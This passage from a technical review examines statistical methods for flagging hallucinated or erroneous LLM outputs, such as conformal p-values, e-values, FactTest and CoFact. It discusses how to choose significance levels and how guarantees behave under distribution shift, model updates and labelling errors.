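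### Is a simple threshold enough?

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) compared E-valuator with a simpler monitor, which raises an alarm the first time the verifier's score falls below a fixed cut-off. They calibrated one cut-off to limit the false-alarm rate on average and another to limit it for most calibration sets. The main test used MATH solutions written by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90 per cent of the problems, and Mistral-7B, which solved 26 per cent.

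The version of E-valuator with the 1/alpha threshold exceeded its false-alarm limit for Mistral-7B when the limit was 0.05 or 0.10. This may be because Mistral-7B was right only 26 per cent of the time, which left few successful attempts from which to learn the likelihood ratio. The version with the calibrated threshold stayed within its limit, as did both simple monitors.

With the stronger guarantee, the simple monitor had about the same power as the calibrated E-valuator. This contradicts the HotpotQA results above, where a calibrated threshold on the verifier's score caught less than half as many failing attempts as E-valuator. A likely reason is that Schirmer and colleagues used a better verifier. If one very low score is convincing evidence of failure, adding weaker evidence from other steps helps little.

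They also found that the simple monitors raised alarms earlier, after about half the solution. But they measured each monitor's delay only on the failing solutions it caught. Suppose two monitors catch the same 70 failures halfway through, and the second also catches 20 more at the last step. The second monitor's average delay is then 61 per cent of the solution, compared with 50 per cent for the first, although it was never slower to catch the same failure. This could explain part of the difference, since the E-valuator versions caught more failures overall.

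Power fell sharply when Schirmer and colleagues replaced the verifier with the lowest token log-probability in each step, which takes almost no computation. At a false-alarm rate near 0.3, the monitors caught about half of Mistral-7B's wrong solutions using log-probabilities, compared with more than 90 per cent using the verifier.

According to Schirmer and colleagues, one advantage of the simple monitor is that it can limit missed failures instead of false alarms, which E-valuator cannot do. But Sadhuka and colleagues point out that E-valuator can do this if the tester swaps the two hypotheses. The null hypothesis is then that an attempt will fail, and the test clears the attempt once there is enough evidence of success.

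### Keeping the steps before the first error

If a mathematical solution has a mistake in step 4, its first three steps may still be useful. Dhillon, Pandeva and colleagues test every opening part of a solution, from the first step alone to the whole text. The null hypothesis is that the part contains an error. A model trained to check mathematical steps gives each part a score f, which is higher if the part looks correct. For each calibration problem, they record the highest f of any part that contains an error, or 0 if no part does. The e-value of a new part is its f divided by the average of that f and all the calibration values.

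If 99 calibration values add up to 30 and a new part has an f of 60, the average of all 100 values is 0.9. The new part's e-value is 60/0.9, or about 67. The reciprocal is 0.015, so a user who sets alpha at 0.05 keeps the part. The probability of keeping any part that contains an error is at most alpha, no matter how many steps the solution has, because each calibration value is the highest f among the incorrect parts of one problem.

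A conformal p-value built from the same maxima also gives this guarantee, but only the e-value gives a guarantee when the user chooses alpha after seeing the results. In that case, the guarantee is an expected value of at most 1 for a quantity that equals 1/alpha if the user keeps a faulty part and 0 otherwise. On solutions in which experts had marked the first mistake, the e-values met this limit when alpha depended on the scores, but the p-values did not.

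### Certificates that do not cover correctness

*Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) uses an e-process to decide when a model has written enough. At each token, it compares the probability the model gives that token with the probability given by a deliberately weakened version, such as one without the retrieved documents. When the full model has been sufficiently more confident, the e-process crosses its threshold and the system stops writing. The e-process can give a valid guarantee about whether the model has written enough, but not about whether the answer is true.

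The method limits the error of stopping before the answer has settled, but a settled answer can still be wrong. Of the answers with strong evidence by this measure, between 13 per cent (on logic problems) and 23 per cent (on legal questions) were incorrect. In a test on three datasets, waiting for the end of a sentence and for a simple check, such as recalculating the arithmetic, reduced the share of incorrect answers from 18.5 to 10.9 per cent.

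This e-process also relies on estimates, in this case of the average and spread of the evidence. With a 10 per cent limit on stopping too early, the system did so 12.4 per cent of the time with the plain estimates and 8.3 per cent after Shihab and colleagues added safety margins.

Lee, Han and Kim's method for deciding when a model can stop reasoning needs no calibration data. Its most successful version tracks how long the model's provisional answer has stayed the same. The null hypothesis is that this measure of stability has no tendency to rise above its recent trend, and alpha limits the chance of stopping when that is true. If a model settles early on a wrong answer and repeats it, the null hypothesis is false, so alpha doesn't limit the chance that the method stops and returns that answer.

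## What the significance level bounds and how to choose it

An alpha of 0.05 is a promise about 5 per cent of something, but the methods described so far count different things.

| The test presumes that | Proposed by | With alpha at 0.05, at most 5 per cent of | Alpha does not limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| the output is sound | Li and colleagues | sound outputs raise a false alarm | hallucinations accepted |
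| this option is the correct one | Ye | questions lose their true option | wrong options kept |
| the answer is wrong | Nie and colleagues | wrong answers pass the test | correct answers refused |
| the answer is wrong, in a batch | Gui and colleagues | accepted answers are wrong, on average | correct answers refused |

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and the significance level is 5%. A test whose null hypothesis is that an answer is correct may flag about 40 of the 800 correct answers. If the null hypothesis is instead that the answer is wrong, the test may accept about 10 of the 200 wrong ones. Limiting the false discovery rate to 5% allows about 30 wrong answers if the system accepts 600, and fewer if it accepts fewer.

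These differences are easy to miss because "false positive" means different errors in different papers. Nie and colleagues use it for a hallucination that the test accepts, whereas Villani and colleagues use it for a sound answer that the test flags.

### How many flagged outputs are hallucinated?

None of these limits is the probability that a flagged output is hallucinated. That probability also depends on the test's power and on the hallucination rate h, the share of all outputs that are hallucinated:

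share of flagged outputs that are hallucinated = power × h / [power × h + false-alarm rate × (1 − h)].

Medical statisticians call this the positive predictive value. In *Neyman-Pearson Hypothesis Testing, Epistemic Reliability and Pragmatic Value-Laden Asymmetric Error Risks*, Kubiak, Kawalec and Kiersztyn (2021) use it to ask how often statistical tests lead to true conclusions.

The combined test by Li and colleagues typically had a power of about 75 per cent at a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. In the 80 experiments by Villani and colleagues, the hallucination rate ranged from 4 to 78 per cent, with a median of 27 per cent. The two studies labelled hallucinations differently, so combining their figures only illustrates the effect. For 10,000 outputs:

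| Hallucination rate | Hallucinations flagged | False alarms | Flagged outputs that are hallucinated | Accepted outputs that are hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 300 | 960 | 23.8% | 1.1% |
| 27% | 2,025 | 730 | 73.5% | 9.3% |
| 78% | 5,850 | 220 | 96.4% | 49.6% |

The same test at the same alpha gives mostly false alarms when the model rarely hallucinates. When the model usually hallucinates, nearly every flag is correct, but about half of the accepted outputs are hallucinated.

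A calibration set of sound outputs contains no information about the hallucination rate, so the tester has to estimate the rate by checking a random sample of outputs. A small sample gives an imprecise estimate. If 8 of 200 outputs are hallucinated, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate runs from 1.7 to 7.7 per cent, and the share of flags that are correct could be anywhere from 12 to 39 per cent.

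The hallucination rate also depends on the labelling method. For Llama-3.1-8B on CoQA, Li and colleagues counted 63 per cent of prompts as hallucinated when they compared the wording of the answers with the reference, and 84 per cent when a language model judged the answers.

### The p-value of a single output

Flagged outputs include some with p-values far below alpha, so an output that barely meets the threshold is less likely to be hallucinated than the average flagged one. How much less depends on the shape of the score distributions. Suppose the scores of sound and hallucinated outputs follow normal distributions with equal spread, far enough apart to give 75 per cent power at a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities that an output with a given p-value is hallucinated:

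| p-value | Hallucination rate 4% | Hallucination rate 27% | Hallucination rate 78% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7% | 40% | 87% |
| 0.05 | 13% | 58% | 93% |
| 0.01 | 37% | 84% | 98% |

If a model hallucinates 4 per cent of the time, an output to which this detector gives a p-value of 0.05 has a 13 per cent chance of being a hallucination, so reading that p-value as a 95 per cent chance would be badly wrong. The detector is a good one, with an AUROC of 0.92, and a weaker one would usually give probabilities closer to the overall hallucination rate.

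### What a lower alpha costs

Lowering alpha reduces false alarms but increases missed hallucinations. For the detector above, cutting the false-alarm rate from 10 to 5 per cent lowers power from 75 to 62 per cent, and cutting it to 1 per cent lowers power to 36 per cent.

When the test presumes that the answer is wrong, a lower alpha makes it refuse more correct answers. Nie and colleagues report how many questions a fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B answered at three levels of alpha, and how accurately. Combined with the accuracy they list for the fine-tuned model on all questions, these figures give approximate rates for both errors:

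| Alpha | ParaRel: wrong answers accepted | ParaRel: correct answers refused | FEVER: wrong answers accepted | FEVER: correct answers refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 12% | 33% | 8% | 46% |
| 0.10 | 6% | 53% | 5% | 48% |
| 0.05 | 3% | 74% | 2% | 51% |

On ParaRel, lowering alpha from 0.15 to 0.05 more than doubles the share of correct answers that the system withholds. On FEVER, the same change raises that share by only 5 percentage points, so a tester has little reason to choose 0.15. An alpha that is sensible for one task can therefore withhold too many correct answers on another, even with the same model and the same kind of score.

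### Choosing alpha from the cost of each error

The 0.05 level is only a convention. Jerzy Neyman, who developed this approach to testing with Egon Pearson, wrote in 1950 that the two types of error are rarely equally important and that the choice of test must reflect this (cited in Kubiak et al.).

Suppose a false alarm costs F and a missed hallucination costs M, both measured relative to the correct decision. If the test presumes soundness and its false-alarm rate equals alpha, the expected cost per output is

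(1 − h) × α × F + h × (1 − power) × M.

Raising alpha by a tiny amount adds false alarms, at a cost of (1 − h) × F per unit of alpha. It also catches more hallucinations, which saves h × M × s, where s is the gain in power per unit of alpha. For most useful scores, s is large when alpha is small and falls as alpha rises. The tester should therefore keep raising alpha until the two are equal:

s = (1 − h) × F / (h × M).

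This is the same as flagging an output whenever its probability of being hallucinated exceeds F / (F + M). If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the tester should flag anything with more than about a 1 per cent chance of being hallucinated. If the two are equally bad, the tester should flag only outputs that are more likely hallucinated than not.

Consider two services that use the detector above, each with a hallucination rate of 4 per cent. One is a medical assistant, where a false alarm costs a pharmacist a few minutes and a missed hallucination costs 100 times as much. The other is a casual search tool, where an unnecessary warning is as annoying as a wrong answer about a film's release date. With the cost of a false alarm as the unit, 1,000 answers give:

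| Alpha | False alarms | Missed hallucinations | Medical assistant: total cost | Casual search: total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 40 | 4,000 | 40 |
| 0.005 | 5 | 29 | 2,930 | 34 |
| 0.05 | 48 | 15 | 1,560 | 63 |
| 0.10 | 96 | 10 | 1,100 | 106 |
| 0.40 | 384 | 1.8 | 560 | 386 |
| Flag everything | 960 | 0 | 960 | 960 |

The best alpha is about 0.40 for the medical assistant and 0.005 for casual search. The conventional 0.05 nearly triples the medical assistant's costs, and for casual search it is worse than having no detector.

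This test presumes that an output is sound, which is the only reason an alpha of 0.40 looks reckless. The cut-off lets through about 4 per cent of hallucinations, so its alpha would be about 0.04 in a test that presumes the output is wrong. In that same test, the alpha for casual search would be about 0.73.

The best alpha depends as much on the hallucination rate as on the costs. If the search tool hallucinated 27 per cent of the time instead of 4, its best alpha would rise from 0.005 to 0.07, because each flag would be more likely to be right.

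Many organizations will not want to put a price on a patient's injury. They can instead start from their alpha and calculate how bad a miss would have to be, relative to a false alarm, for that alpha to be the best choice. With this detector and a hallucination rate of 4 per cent, an alpha of 0.05 is the best choice only if a miss is 6.5 times as bad as a false alarm. At a rate of 78 per cent, it is the best choice only if a miss is about a thirteenth as bad, which hardly anyone would accept for medical advice.

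Kubiak and colleagues object that choosing error rates for practical reasons can make a test less reliable as a guide to the truth. In one of their examples, the null hypothesis is true 95 per cent of the time, alpha is 0.55 and power is 99 per cent. The test is right only 48 per cent of the time. The medical assistant's test does somewhat better, at 61 per cent, although accepting every answer would be right 96 per cent of the time. The objection is sound if the verdicts are meant to be believed. But the pharmacist treats a flag as a request to check an answer, so the number of correct verdicts matters less than the harm wrong ones cause.

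The tester has to estimate s from labelled hallucinations, even when the test itself needs only sound outputs. These hallucinations, and any sound outputs used to choose alpha, should be separate from the calibration set. Otherwise the choice of alpha depends on the calibration scores, and the proof no longer applies.

### A million answers a day

Alpha limits the rate of false alarms, so their number grows with the number of outputs. If a chatbot gives a million answers a day and 4 per cent are hallucinated, a test with alpha at 0.05 will raise up to 48,000 false alarms a day. The detector above would also flag about 25,000 hallucinations. If each reviewer can check 100 answers a day, checking every flagged answer would take up to about 730 reviewers.

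The share of flags that are right is the same as with 1,000 answers, but the number of reviewers, rather than how bad each error is, may now determine which alpha the company can use. If it can check only 10,000 answers a day, it would need an alpha of about 0.0024, which gives about 2,300 false alarms and catches about 7,700 of the 40,000 hallucinations. A p-value that small also requires at least 416 calibration outputs.

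### Choosing alpha after seeing the p-value

If a tester has set alpha at 0.05 and an output gets a p-value of 0.003, it is a mistake to report that the test flagged the output at the stricter level of 0.005. Hemerik and Koning (2024) show why in *Choosing alpha post hoc*, using the example of a researcher who uses 0.005 whenever the p-value is that small and 0.05 otherwise.

Out of 1,000 sound outputs, about 5 will have a p-value of 0.005 or less, and another 45 will have one between 0.005 and 0.05. The tester flags all 50, so the overall false-alarm rate is still 5 per cent. But the tester chooses a level of 0.005 only when the p-value is already that low, so the false-alarm rate among sound outputs tested at that level is 100 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent.

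Hemerik and Koning measure the damage by scoring each false alarm as 1/alpha and every other result as 0. For any alpha fixed in advance, the score averages at most 1 over sound outputs. In the example, it averages 1.9. If the tester instead sets alpha equal to the p-value whenever the p-value is below 0.05, the average is infinite for a continuous p-value.

Raising alpha is more obviously harmful. A tester who starts at 0.05 but switches to 0.10 whenever a suspicious output has a p-value of 0.08 is really testing at 0.10.

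Chugg, Lardy and colleagues (2025), in *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing*, find the classical rule too restrictive. It forbids changing alpha during an experiment, even if the harm from false positives has changed. It also leads to the same decision whether a p-value is far below alpha or just below it. A hallucination detector has more freedom than a single experiment because new outputs keep arriving. If the hospital hires more pharmacists, it can raise alpha for tomorrow's answers without losing validity, because the reason for the change is unrelated to the scores.

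E-values allow alpha to depend on the scores as well. In *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value*, Koning (2023) counts 1/alpha as 0 when the test does not reject, and proves that a p-value keeps the average at or below 1 for every way of picking alpha if and only if 1/p is an e-value. An ordinary conformal p-value does not meet this condition. With 999 calibration scores and no ties, the p-value of a sound output is equally likely to be 1/1,000, 2/1,000 and so on up to 1. The average of 1/p is therefore 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000, or about 7.5.

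Dhillon, Pandeva and colleagues measured how often a user keeps a faulty part of a mathematical solution. In one experiment, the user decides what fraction of each solution to keep, then sets alpha to the largest value among the parts kept. The average error rate was higher than the average alpha with p-values, but about equal or lower with e-values. The e-values ranked the responses as well as the p-values did, but they are more conservative, so the user keeps fewer correct responses at ordinary levels of alpha.

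Even e-values only control an average. A stronger guarantee would keep the error rate at or below each level among the cases where the tester picks that level. According to *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, such a guarantee is generally impossible.

### Does a p-value only relabel the cut-off?

A conformal p-value depends only on the rank of the score, so converting one score into p-values with one calibration set cannot make it better at separating hallucinated outputs from sound ones. The order of the outputs and the AUROC stay the same, except that outputs with different scores may now tie. In a similar case, Villani and colleagues list perplexity and length-normalized entropy as separate methods, but the two have identical AUROCs on all 16 pairs of model and dataset in their main table, as happens when one score is an increasing function of the other. Nie and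 colleagues likewise use the fact that applying an increasing function to FactTest's score does not change its decisions.

The objection is therefore correct about detection, but a detector also needs a cut-off, and a raw score does not come with one. A fixed cut-off can accept very different shares of wrong answers across models and datasets. In experiments by Nie and colleagues, SelfCheckGPT with its cut-off of 0.5 accepted 5 per cent of Mistral-7B's wrong answers on FEVER, 47 per cent on WiCE, and 92 per cent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's wrong answers on ParaRel. FactTest with semantic entropy and alpha at 0.10 accepted between 5 and 8 per cent of wrong answers in all seven cases tested (Mistral-7B on four datasets and three commercial models on ParaRel).

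This control comes from the calibration data, and p-values are a convenient way to use them. A tester could get the same control by setting the cut-off directly at the right calibration score.

P-values are more useful when there are several scores, because they put an entropy, a word overlap and a graph eigenvalue on one scale. Combining them can change the order of the outputs, and therefore the AUROC. For the reasoning model Qwen3-4B on CoQA, where some scores were worse than guessing, Li and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 76 per cent by combining p-values, compared with 68 per cent for majority voting and 47 per cent for averaging. Averaging did better with Qwen2.5-Math on school mathematics problems, reaching 65 per cent compared with 62 per cent for the combined p-values.

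A common scale can help even with a single score if the outputs are of different kinds. Suppose a maximum token entropy of 1.4 is rare among short sound answers, with a p-value of 0.02, while 1.8 is fairly common among long ones, with a p-value of 0.15. The long answer is more suspect by raw score, but the short one is more suspect by p-values calibrated separately by length. The p-value ranking is better if short and long answers are hallucinated about equally often. If long answers are hallucinated far more often, the long one may still be the likelier hallucination, because equal p-values mean equal false-alarm rates, not equal chances of being wrong.

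## Whether the guarantee holds outside the calibration data

Nie and colleagues call FactTest "distribution-free", which in statistics means that the scores can follow any distribution. The proof still requires new wrong answers to come from the same distribution as those in the calibration set. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoFact*, object that real prompts often break this requirement. For example, the share of queries about Covid-19 rose and fell sharply during the pandemic. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, conclude that calibration data must closely match the conditions in which people use the system.

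Both sides are right about the mathematics. The practical question is how far the error rate moves when the questions change.

### How 5 per cent becomes 20

Suppose a tester calibrates on 1,200 sound answers, of which 1,000 are to easy questions and 200 to hard ones. Models tend to be less sure of themselves on hard questions even when they are right, so sound answers to those questions have higher scores. With alpha at 0.05, the cut-off flags 60 of the 1,200 answers. Of these, 20 are to easy questions (2 per cent of the easy group) and 40 are to hard ones (20 per cent of the hard group). The false-alarm rate then depends on what users ask:

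| Share of sound answers that are to hard questions | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| One in six, as in the calibration set | 5% |
| Half | 11% |
| All | 20% |

If a company moves this detector from a homework helper to a service for researchers, the false-alarm rate could quadruple even though the model, the score and the cut-off stay the same. If the questions become easier instead, the false-alarm rate stays within the limit, but the cut-off is stricter than necessary, so the detector misses hallucinations it could have caught.

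Hard questions are less likely to break the guarantee of a test whose null hypothesis is that the answer is wrong, because the test flags wrong answers that the model gives hesitantly. The guarantee may fail when users start asking questions that the model gets wrong with confidence, such as questions about common misconceptions.

A change in the hallucination rate alone affects neither kind of test, because each calibrates on only one kind of answer. It does affect methods that calibrate on both kinds together. If the share of substandard outputs is twice that in the calibration data, the false discovery rate of Conformal Alignment can reach about twice alpha.

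Chen and colleagues tested such a change on the method in Mohri and Hashimoto's *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024). The method splits a response into claims and deletes those that look too suspect. It sets the cut-off for deletion so that, in at least a share 1 − α of responses, all the remaining claims are true. Chen and colleagues replaced 10, 25 or 50 per cent of the true claims with plausible false ones written by a language model. The share of fully true responses fell sharply below the target as the number of false claims rose.

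Adding similar false claims to the calibration data allowed the method to meet its target again, if those claims were at least as common there as in the test data. But this also made the cut-off stricter, which left many more responses with no claims. Testers also rarely know how common such claims will be.

### One topic or group of users

In the example, even when the new questions match the calibration set, the promised false-alarm rate of 5 per cent holds only on average. Someone who asks only hard questions sees 20 per cent of sound answers flagged. Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge this limitation in their own guarantee, and say that results for a single domain or user may differ significantly from the target. Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, criticise the use of one threshold for all prompts for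 the same reason, and propose a threshold that depends on features of the prompt.

A simpler remedy is to calibrate each group separately, as *GridAnchor* does for types of claim. This also protects against changes in the mix of groups, because if the false-alarm rate is at most 5 per cent in every group, it is at most 5 per cent in any mixture. However, each group needs enough calibration answers, and the tester has to identify the right groups. A tester who separates medical from legal questions may still overlook users who write in a second language.

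The tester also has to know which group a new question belongs to. Using the hardest group's cut-off for every question avoids this and is safe for any mixture, but it makes the test too cautious on easy questions. In *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) instead train a classifier to estimate the probability that a question comes from each domain. If a question has a 70 per cent chance of being hard, the hard calibration scores together get 70 per cent of the weight in setting its cut-off, and the easy ones get 30 per cent.

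This guarantee holds if the classifier's probabilities are the true ones. Wang and colleagues prove that it also holds under the weaker condition that, within every mixture the system might meet, the probabilities are right on average among questions that receive the same prediction. If the tester averages the predictions over a whole batch of new questions, they only need to be right on average over the batch's mixture. None of these results covers a domain that is missing from the calibration data.

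When the calibration examples have no domain labels, Wang and colleagues keep those most similar in meaning to the new question and give the closest ones the most weight. They have no proof that this works. They tested it on Llama-3-8B's answers to random mixtures of trivia and school mathematics questions, aiming to catch a fixed share of hallucinations. Ordinary calibration came close to the target on average but varied widely across mixtures, while the similarity method varied less. Trivia and mathematics are easy to tell apart, so subtler differences between domains would be a harder test. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* also weights calibration examples by their closeness to the new prompt.

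### FactTest and density ratios

Nie and colleagues extend FactTest to covariate shift, where the mix of questions and answers changes but the probability that a given answer to a given question is correct stays the same. This assumption fails if the facts change, for instance when a country elects a new president.

The correction uses the density ratio, which is the frequency of a type of case in the new data divided by its frequency in the calibration data. In the example above, suppose half of the new sound answers are to hard questions, compared with one in six in the calibration set. The ratio is then 3 for hard questions and 0.6 for easy ones.

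FactTest applies the ratio to wrong answers, but the arithmetic is the same. It keeps each calibration answer with probability w/B, where w is the answer's ratio and B is the largest possible ratio. If B is 3, it would keep all 200 hard cases in the example and about 200 of the 1,000 easy ones, which gives the required half-and-half mix. It then sets the cut-off from the kept cases in the usual way.

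On average, only one in every B cases is kept. If B is 10, a tester needs about 590 wrong answers to keep the 59 that FactTest requires when α and δ are both 0.05. If users ask a kind of question that never occurs in the calibration data, no finite B exists and the method does not work.

The theorem assumes that the tester knows the ratios exactly, but Nie and colleagues estimate them by training a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. If the two sets are equally large and the classifier gives a case a 75 per cent chance of being new, the estimated ratio for that case is 0.75/0.25, or 3. The new cases do not need labels because, under covariate shift, the ratio for wrong answers is a constant times the ratio for all answers, and the constant cancels in w/B.

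They tried this on ParaRel-OOD, whose questions come from different domains than ParaRel's. They used 1,000 of the new questions to estimate the ratios and about 12,000 for testing. The missed-hallucination rate stayed within the chosen limit. But they set B at the 90th percentile of the estimated ratios to exclude anomalous values, so the procedure gives too little weight to the calibration cases most typical of the new domains. The exact guarantee therefore does not cover this version, even with a perfect classifier.

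A tester who has 1,000 questions from the new domain could also label the model's answers and calibrate on them directly. If the model got even a tenth of them wrong, the tester would have about 100 wrong answers, enough for FactTest without any assumption about density ratios. Reweighting is useful mainly when labelling is too slow or expensive.

### Prompts that keep changing

The reweighting in FactTest requires a sample of the new questions before the system goes into use. CoFact is designed for prompts that arrive one at a time from a distribution that keeps changing. It filters claims as Mohri and Hashimoto's method does, but recalculates the cut-off for every prompt. Earlier methods for changing data usually receive the correct answer after each prediction, but CoFact never does.

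After each prompt, CoFact updates its estimate of the density ratios by running several logistic models that learn over periods of different lengths and giving more weight to those that have performed well. It then uses the ratios as weights when it sets the cut-off. In the example with half hard questions, the old cut-off flags a weighted share of (20 × 0.6 + 40 × 3)/1,200, or 11 per cent. A tester would therefore raise the cut-off until that share was 5 per cent.

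The error limit would hold for every prompt if the ratios were exact. Because they are estimated, Hu and colleagues can only bound the gap between alpha and the average error rate over all T prompts. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the gap is at most 1/√n plus the larger of (V/T)^(2/3) and 1/√T, where n is the number of calibration responses and V is the total distance the distribution has moved. If the distribution moves equally far at every step, V/T does not shrink, so the bound does not approach zero as T grows. With 1,000 calibration responses, 1/√n alone is about 3 percentage points. The proof also assumes that the true ratios have the logistic form used to estimate them.

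Hu and colleagues simulated several patterns of change on two datasets, with a target of 90 per cent fully true responses. These are the results for a gradual shift:

| Method | Medical answers: fully true | Medical answers: claims kept | Biographies: fully true | Biographies: claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed cut-off | 81.1% | 91.2% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Guarantee for each group | 94.0% | 38.9% | 72.4% | 91.0% |
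| CoFact | 89.5% | 71.5% | 89.6% | 74.8% |

The fixed cut-off let through false claims in 19 per cent of medical responses, nearly twice the 10 per cent target. The second method sets its cut-offs to meet the target within predefined groups. Its error rate on biographies far exceeded the target, probably because the shift changed the prompts in ways its groups did not capture.

On real prompts from chatbot users, sorted by date, CoFact fell short of the target for the first 50 prompts and came close to it only after about 150. The fixed cut-off stayed below the target. A system that has to adapt in this way gives its earliest users less protection than stated.

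### Does calibration diversity affect only power?

Li and colleagues state that the diversity of the calibration set mainly affects detection power, "while the false alarm guarantee remains valid". This is true if the new sound prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts, which they do not if users ask about a topic that the calibration set lacks. If the tester in the example had calibrated only on easy questions, the cut-off would have been lower and more than 20 per cent of the sound answers to hard questions would have raised false alarms.

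Repetition in the calibration set can also weaken the guarantee. Suppose 1,000 calibration prompts consist of 100 questions, each worded in ten ways that produce nearly the same score. The set then carries about as much information as 100 independent prompts. With alpha at 0.10, the standard deviation of the false-alarm rate is about 3 percentage points, compared with just under 1 for 1,000 independent prompts.

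To test the method on an unknown mix of prompts, Li and colleagues pooled CoQA and TriviaQA and drew 3,000 calibration prompts from the pool. The AUROC on each dataset changed by less than 0.3 points and power by less than 2. But the pool included both datasets, so the calibration set contained the same kinds of prompts as the test set. They also measured power at a false-alarm rate fixed at 10 per cent, so they could not tell whether that rate would have risen. A direct test would be to calibrate on CoQA alone, fix the cut-off, and count how many sound TriviaQA prompts are flagged.

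The method may be less sensitive to harder questions than the example suggests. A prompt counts as sound only if nearly all of its answers pass, so sound prompts should show little disagreement on any dataset. Harder questions might then reduce the number of sound prompts without much changing the sound prompts' scores.

### Why a model update calls for new calibration

Suppose an update halves the entropy of all a model's answers, right and wrong. Entropy would still separate right from wrong answers as well as before, so the AUROC would stay the same. But compared with the old calibration scores, nearly every new answer would look sound. A detector whose null hypothesis is that an answer is sound would then flag very few answers, and FactTest would accept far more than a fraction alpha of the wrong answers.

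Chen and colleagues list a change of model among the causes of distribution shift, along with changes in how users phrase their prompts. In one experiment, they calibrated the claim filter on 50 cases from GPT-4 and applied it to the output of a small open model, Qwen3-4B. The share of fully true responses could fall below the target, especially when the target was strict, and the drop was largest on competition mathematics. With some scores, the filter still met the target but deleted many more true claims, and those scores did not meet the target consistently with other models. With 50 calibration cases and alpha at 0.10, chance gives the error rate a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, so small shortfalls are weak evidence that the guarantee failed.

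After a model update, the tester can reuse the calibration questions and reference answers, but has to run the new model on the questions, label its answers and recompute the scores. Reweighting the old scores does not replace this step, because the same answer to the same question can get a different score under the new model. *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Self-Evolving Large Language Models via Continual Domain Pretraining* (Zhou and Cheng, 2025) studies models that keep training on new domains, where the problem recurs with each round of training.

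A small audit can reveal that a calibration set is out of date. If alpha is 0.05 and the detector flags 20 of 200 newly checked sound answers, the chance of at least that many flags at a true rate of 5 per cent is about 0.3 per cent.

### Whose definition of hallucination?

Even with a perfectly matched calibration set, the guarantee applies to hallucinations as the labeller defines them. Villani and colleagues leave the definition to an "oracle", which can be a person or another model. Labellers can reasonably disagree, as they might over whether the code editor Visual Studio Code is open-source. Microsoft publishes most of the editor's code under an open-source licence but distributes the finished program under a proprietary one. CoFact deleted the claim that the editor is open-source, which Hu and colleagues present as a success.

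Many experiments label an answer as a hallucination if its ROUGE-L score against the reference answer is below 0.3. If the reference is "Paris", the correct reply "The capital is the French city of Paris" scores 0.22 and is labelled a hallucination. The wrong answer "1 October 1989" is labelled correct because it scores 0.67 against the reference "1 October 1998".

Li and colleagues repeated some experiments with labels from a language model, which rated how well each answer agreed with the reference. For Llama-3.1-8B on CoQA, the AUROCs in per cent were:

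| Score | ROUGE-L labels | Model labels |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical similarity | 87.9 | 73.6 |
| Semantic entropy by counting | 85.2 | 85.8 |
| Spectral score | 89.8 | 93.2 |
| Combined test | 90.4 | 91.1 |

Lexical similarity does much better with ROUGE-L labels because it is an average of ROUGE-L scores, so the score and the labels share some errors. On HaluEval with DeepSeek-v2-Lite, the power of lexical similarity at a 10 per cent false-alarm rate fell from 41 per cent to zero when ROUGE-L labels were replaced with model labels. The combined test was much more stable. But with model labels, the spectral score had a higher AUROC than the combined test for all four models on both CoQA and TriviaQA.

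In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues compared labels from ROUGE-L and GPT-4o mini with human judgement. Three people checked 200 answers by a Mistral model. Agreement with them was 0.14 for ROUGE-L and 0.72 for GPT-4o mini. These figures exaggerate how often ROUGE-L is wrong in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed.

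The paper then evaluates six detection scores again using GPT-4o mini's labels. The largest change was for perplexity with the Mistral model on NQ-Open, a set of questions from Google searches, where the AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. This is a fall of 31 per cent, though the paper reports 45.9 per cent because it divides by the lower figure. Semantic entropy changed less, from an average of 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral and from 0.751 to 0.760 for Llama. The high AUROCs in studies that use ROUGE-L may therefore be partly due to the labels.

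Labelling errors can also undermine the guarantee. Suppose a labeller accepts only 800 of 1,000 correct answers and rejects the other 200 because of their unusual wording. A cut-off calibrated to flag 5 per cent of the accepted answers flags 40 of them. If the rejected answers have higher scores and the detector flags 30 per cent of them, that adds 60 false alarms. The real false-alarm rate across all 1,000 correct answers is then 10 per cent.

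If the labeller wrongly includes hallucinated answers in the calibration set, the cut-off rises and the detector flags fewer answers, whether correct or hallucinated. The detector from the earlier cost examples catches 62 per cent of hallucinations at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. If a tenth of its calibration set is hallucinated, the false-alarm rate falls to about 1.3 per cent, but the detector catches only about 39 per cent of hallucinations.

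Villani and colleagues also flipped up to half of the calibration labels at random. The AUROC hardly changed, as in their tests with a contaminated reference pool, but this result does not show how the false-alarm rate changes when a tester sets the cut-off from mislabelled answers.

The labelling error that most threatens FactTest's guarantee is marking a wrong answer as correct. Labellers are most likely to miss errors that look plausible, and the model may be confident about many of these. Leaving such confident errors out of the calibration set lowers the cut-off, so the test accepts more than a fraction alpha of the wrong answers.

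## Whether the scores can detect hallucinations

Suppose that every day, with the same high probability, a model outputs that a certain politician is a country's finance minister. If the politician resigns overnight, the answer becomes false, but the token probabilities, the sampled answers and the p-value all stay the same.

Most of the scores described so far are computed from the model's own probabilities and answers, without checking the output against the facts or a source text. A small p-value therefore means that an output is unusual compared with sound outputs, not that it is false.

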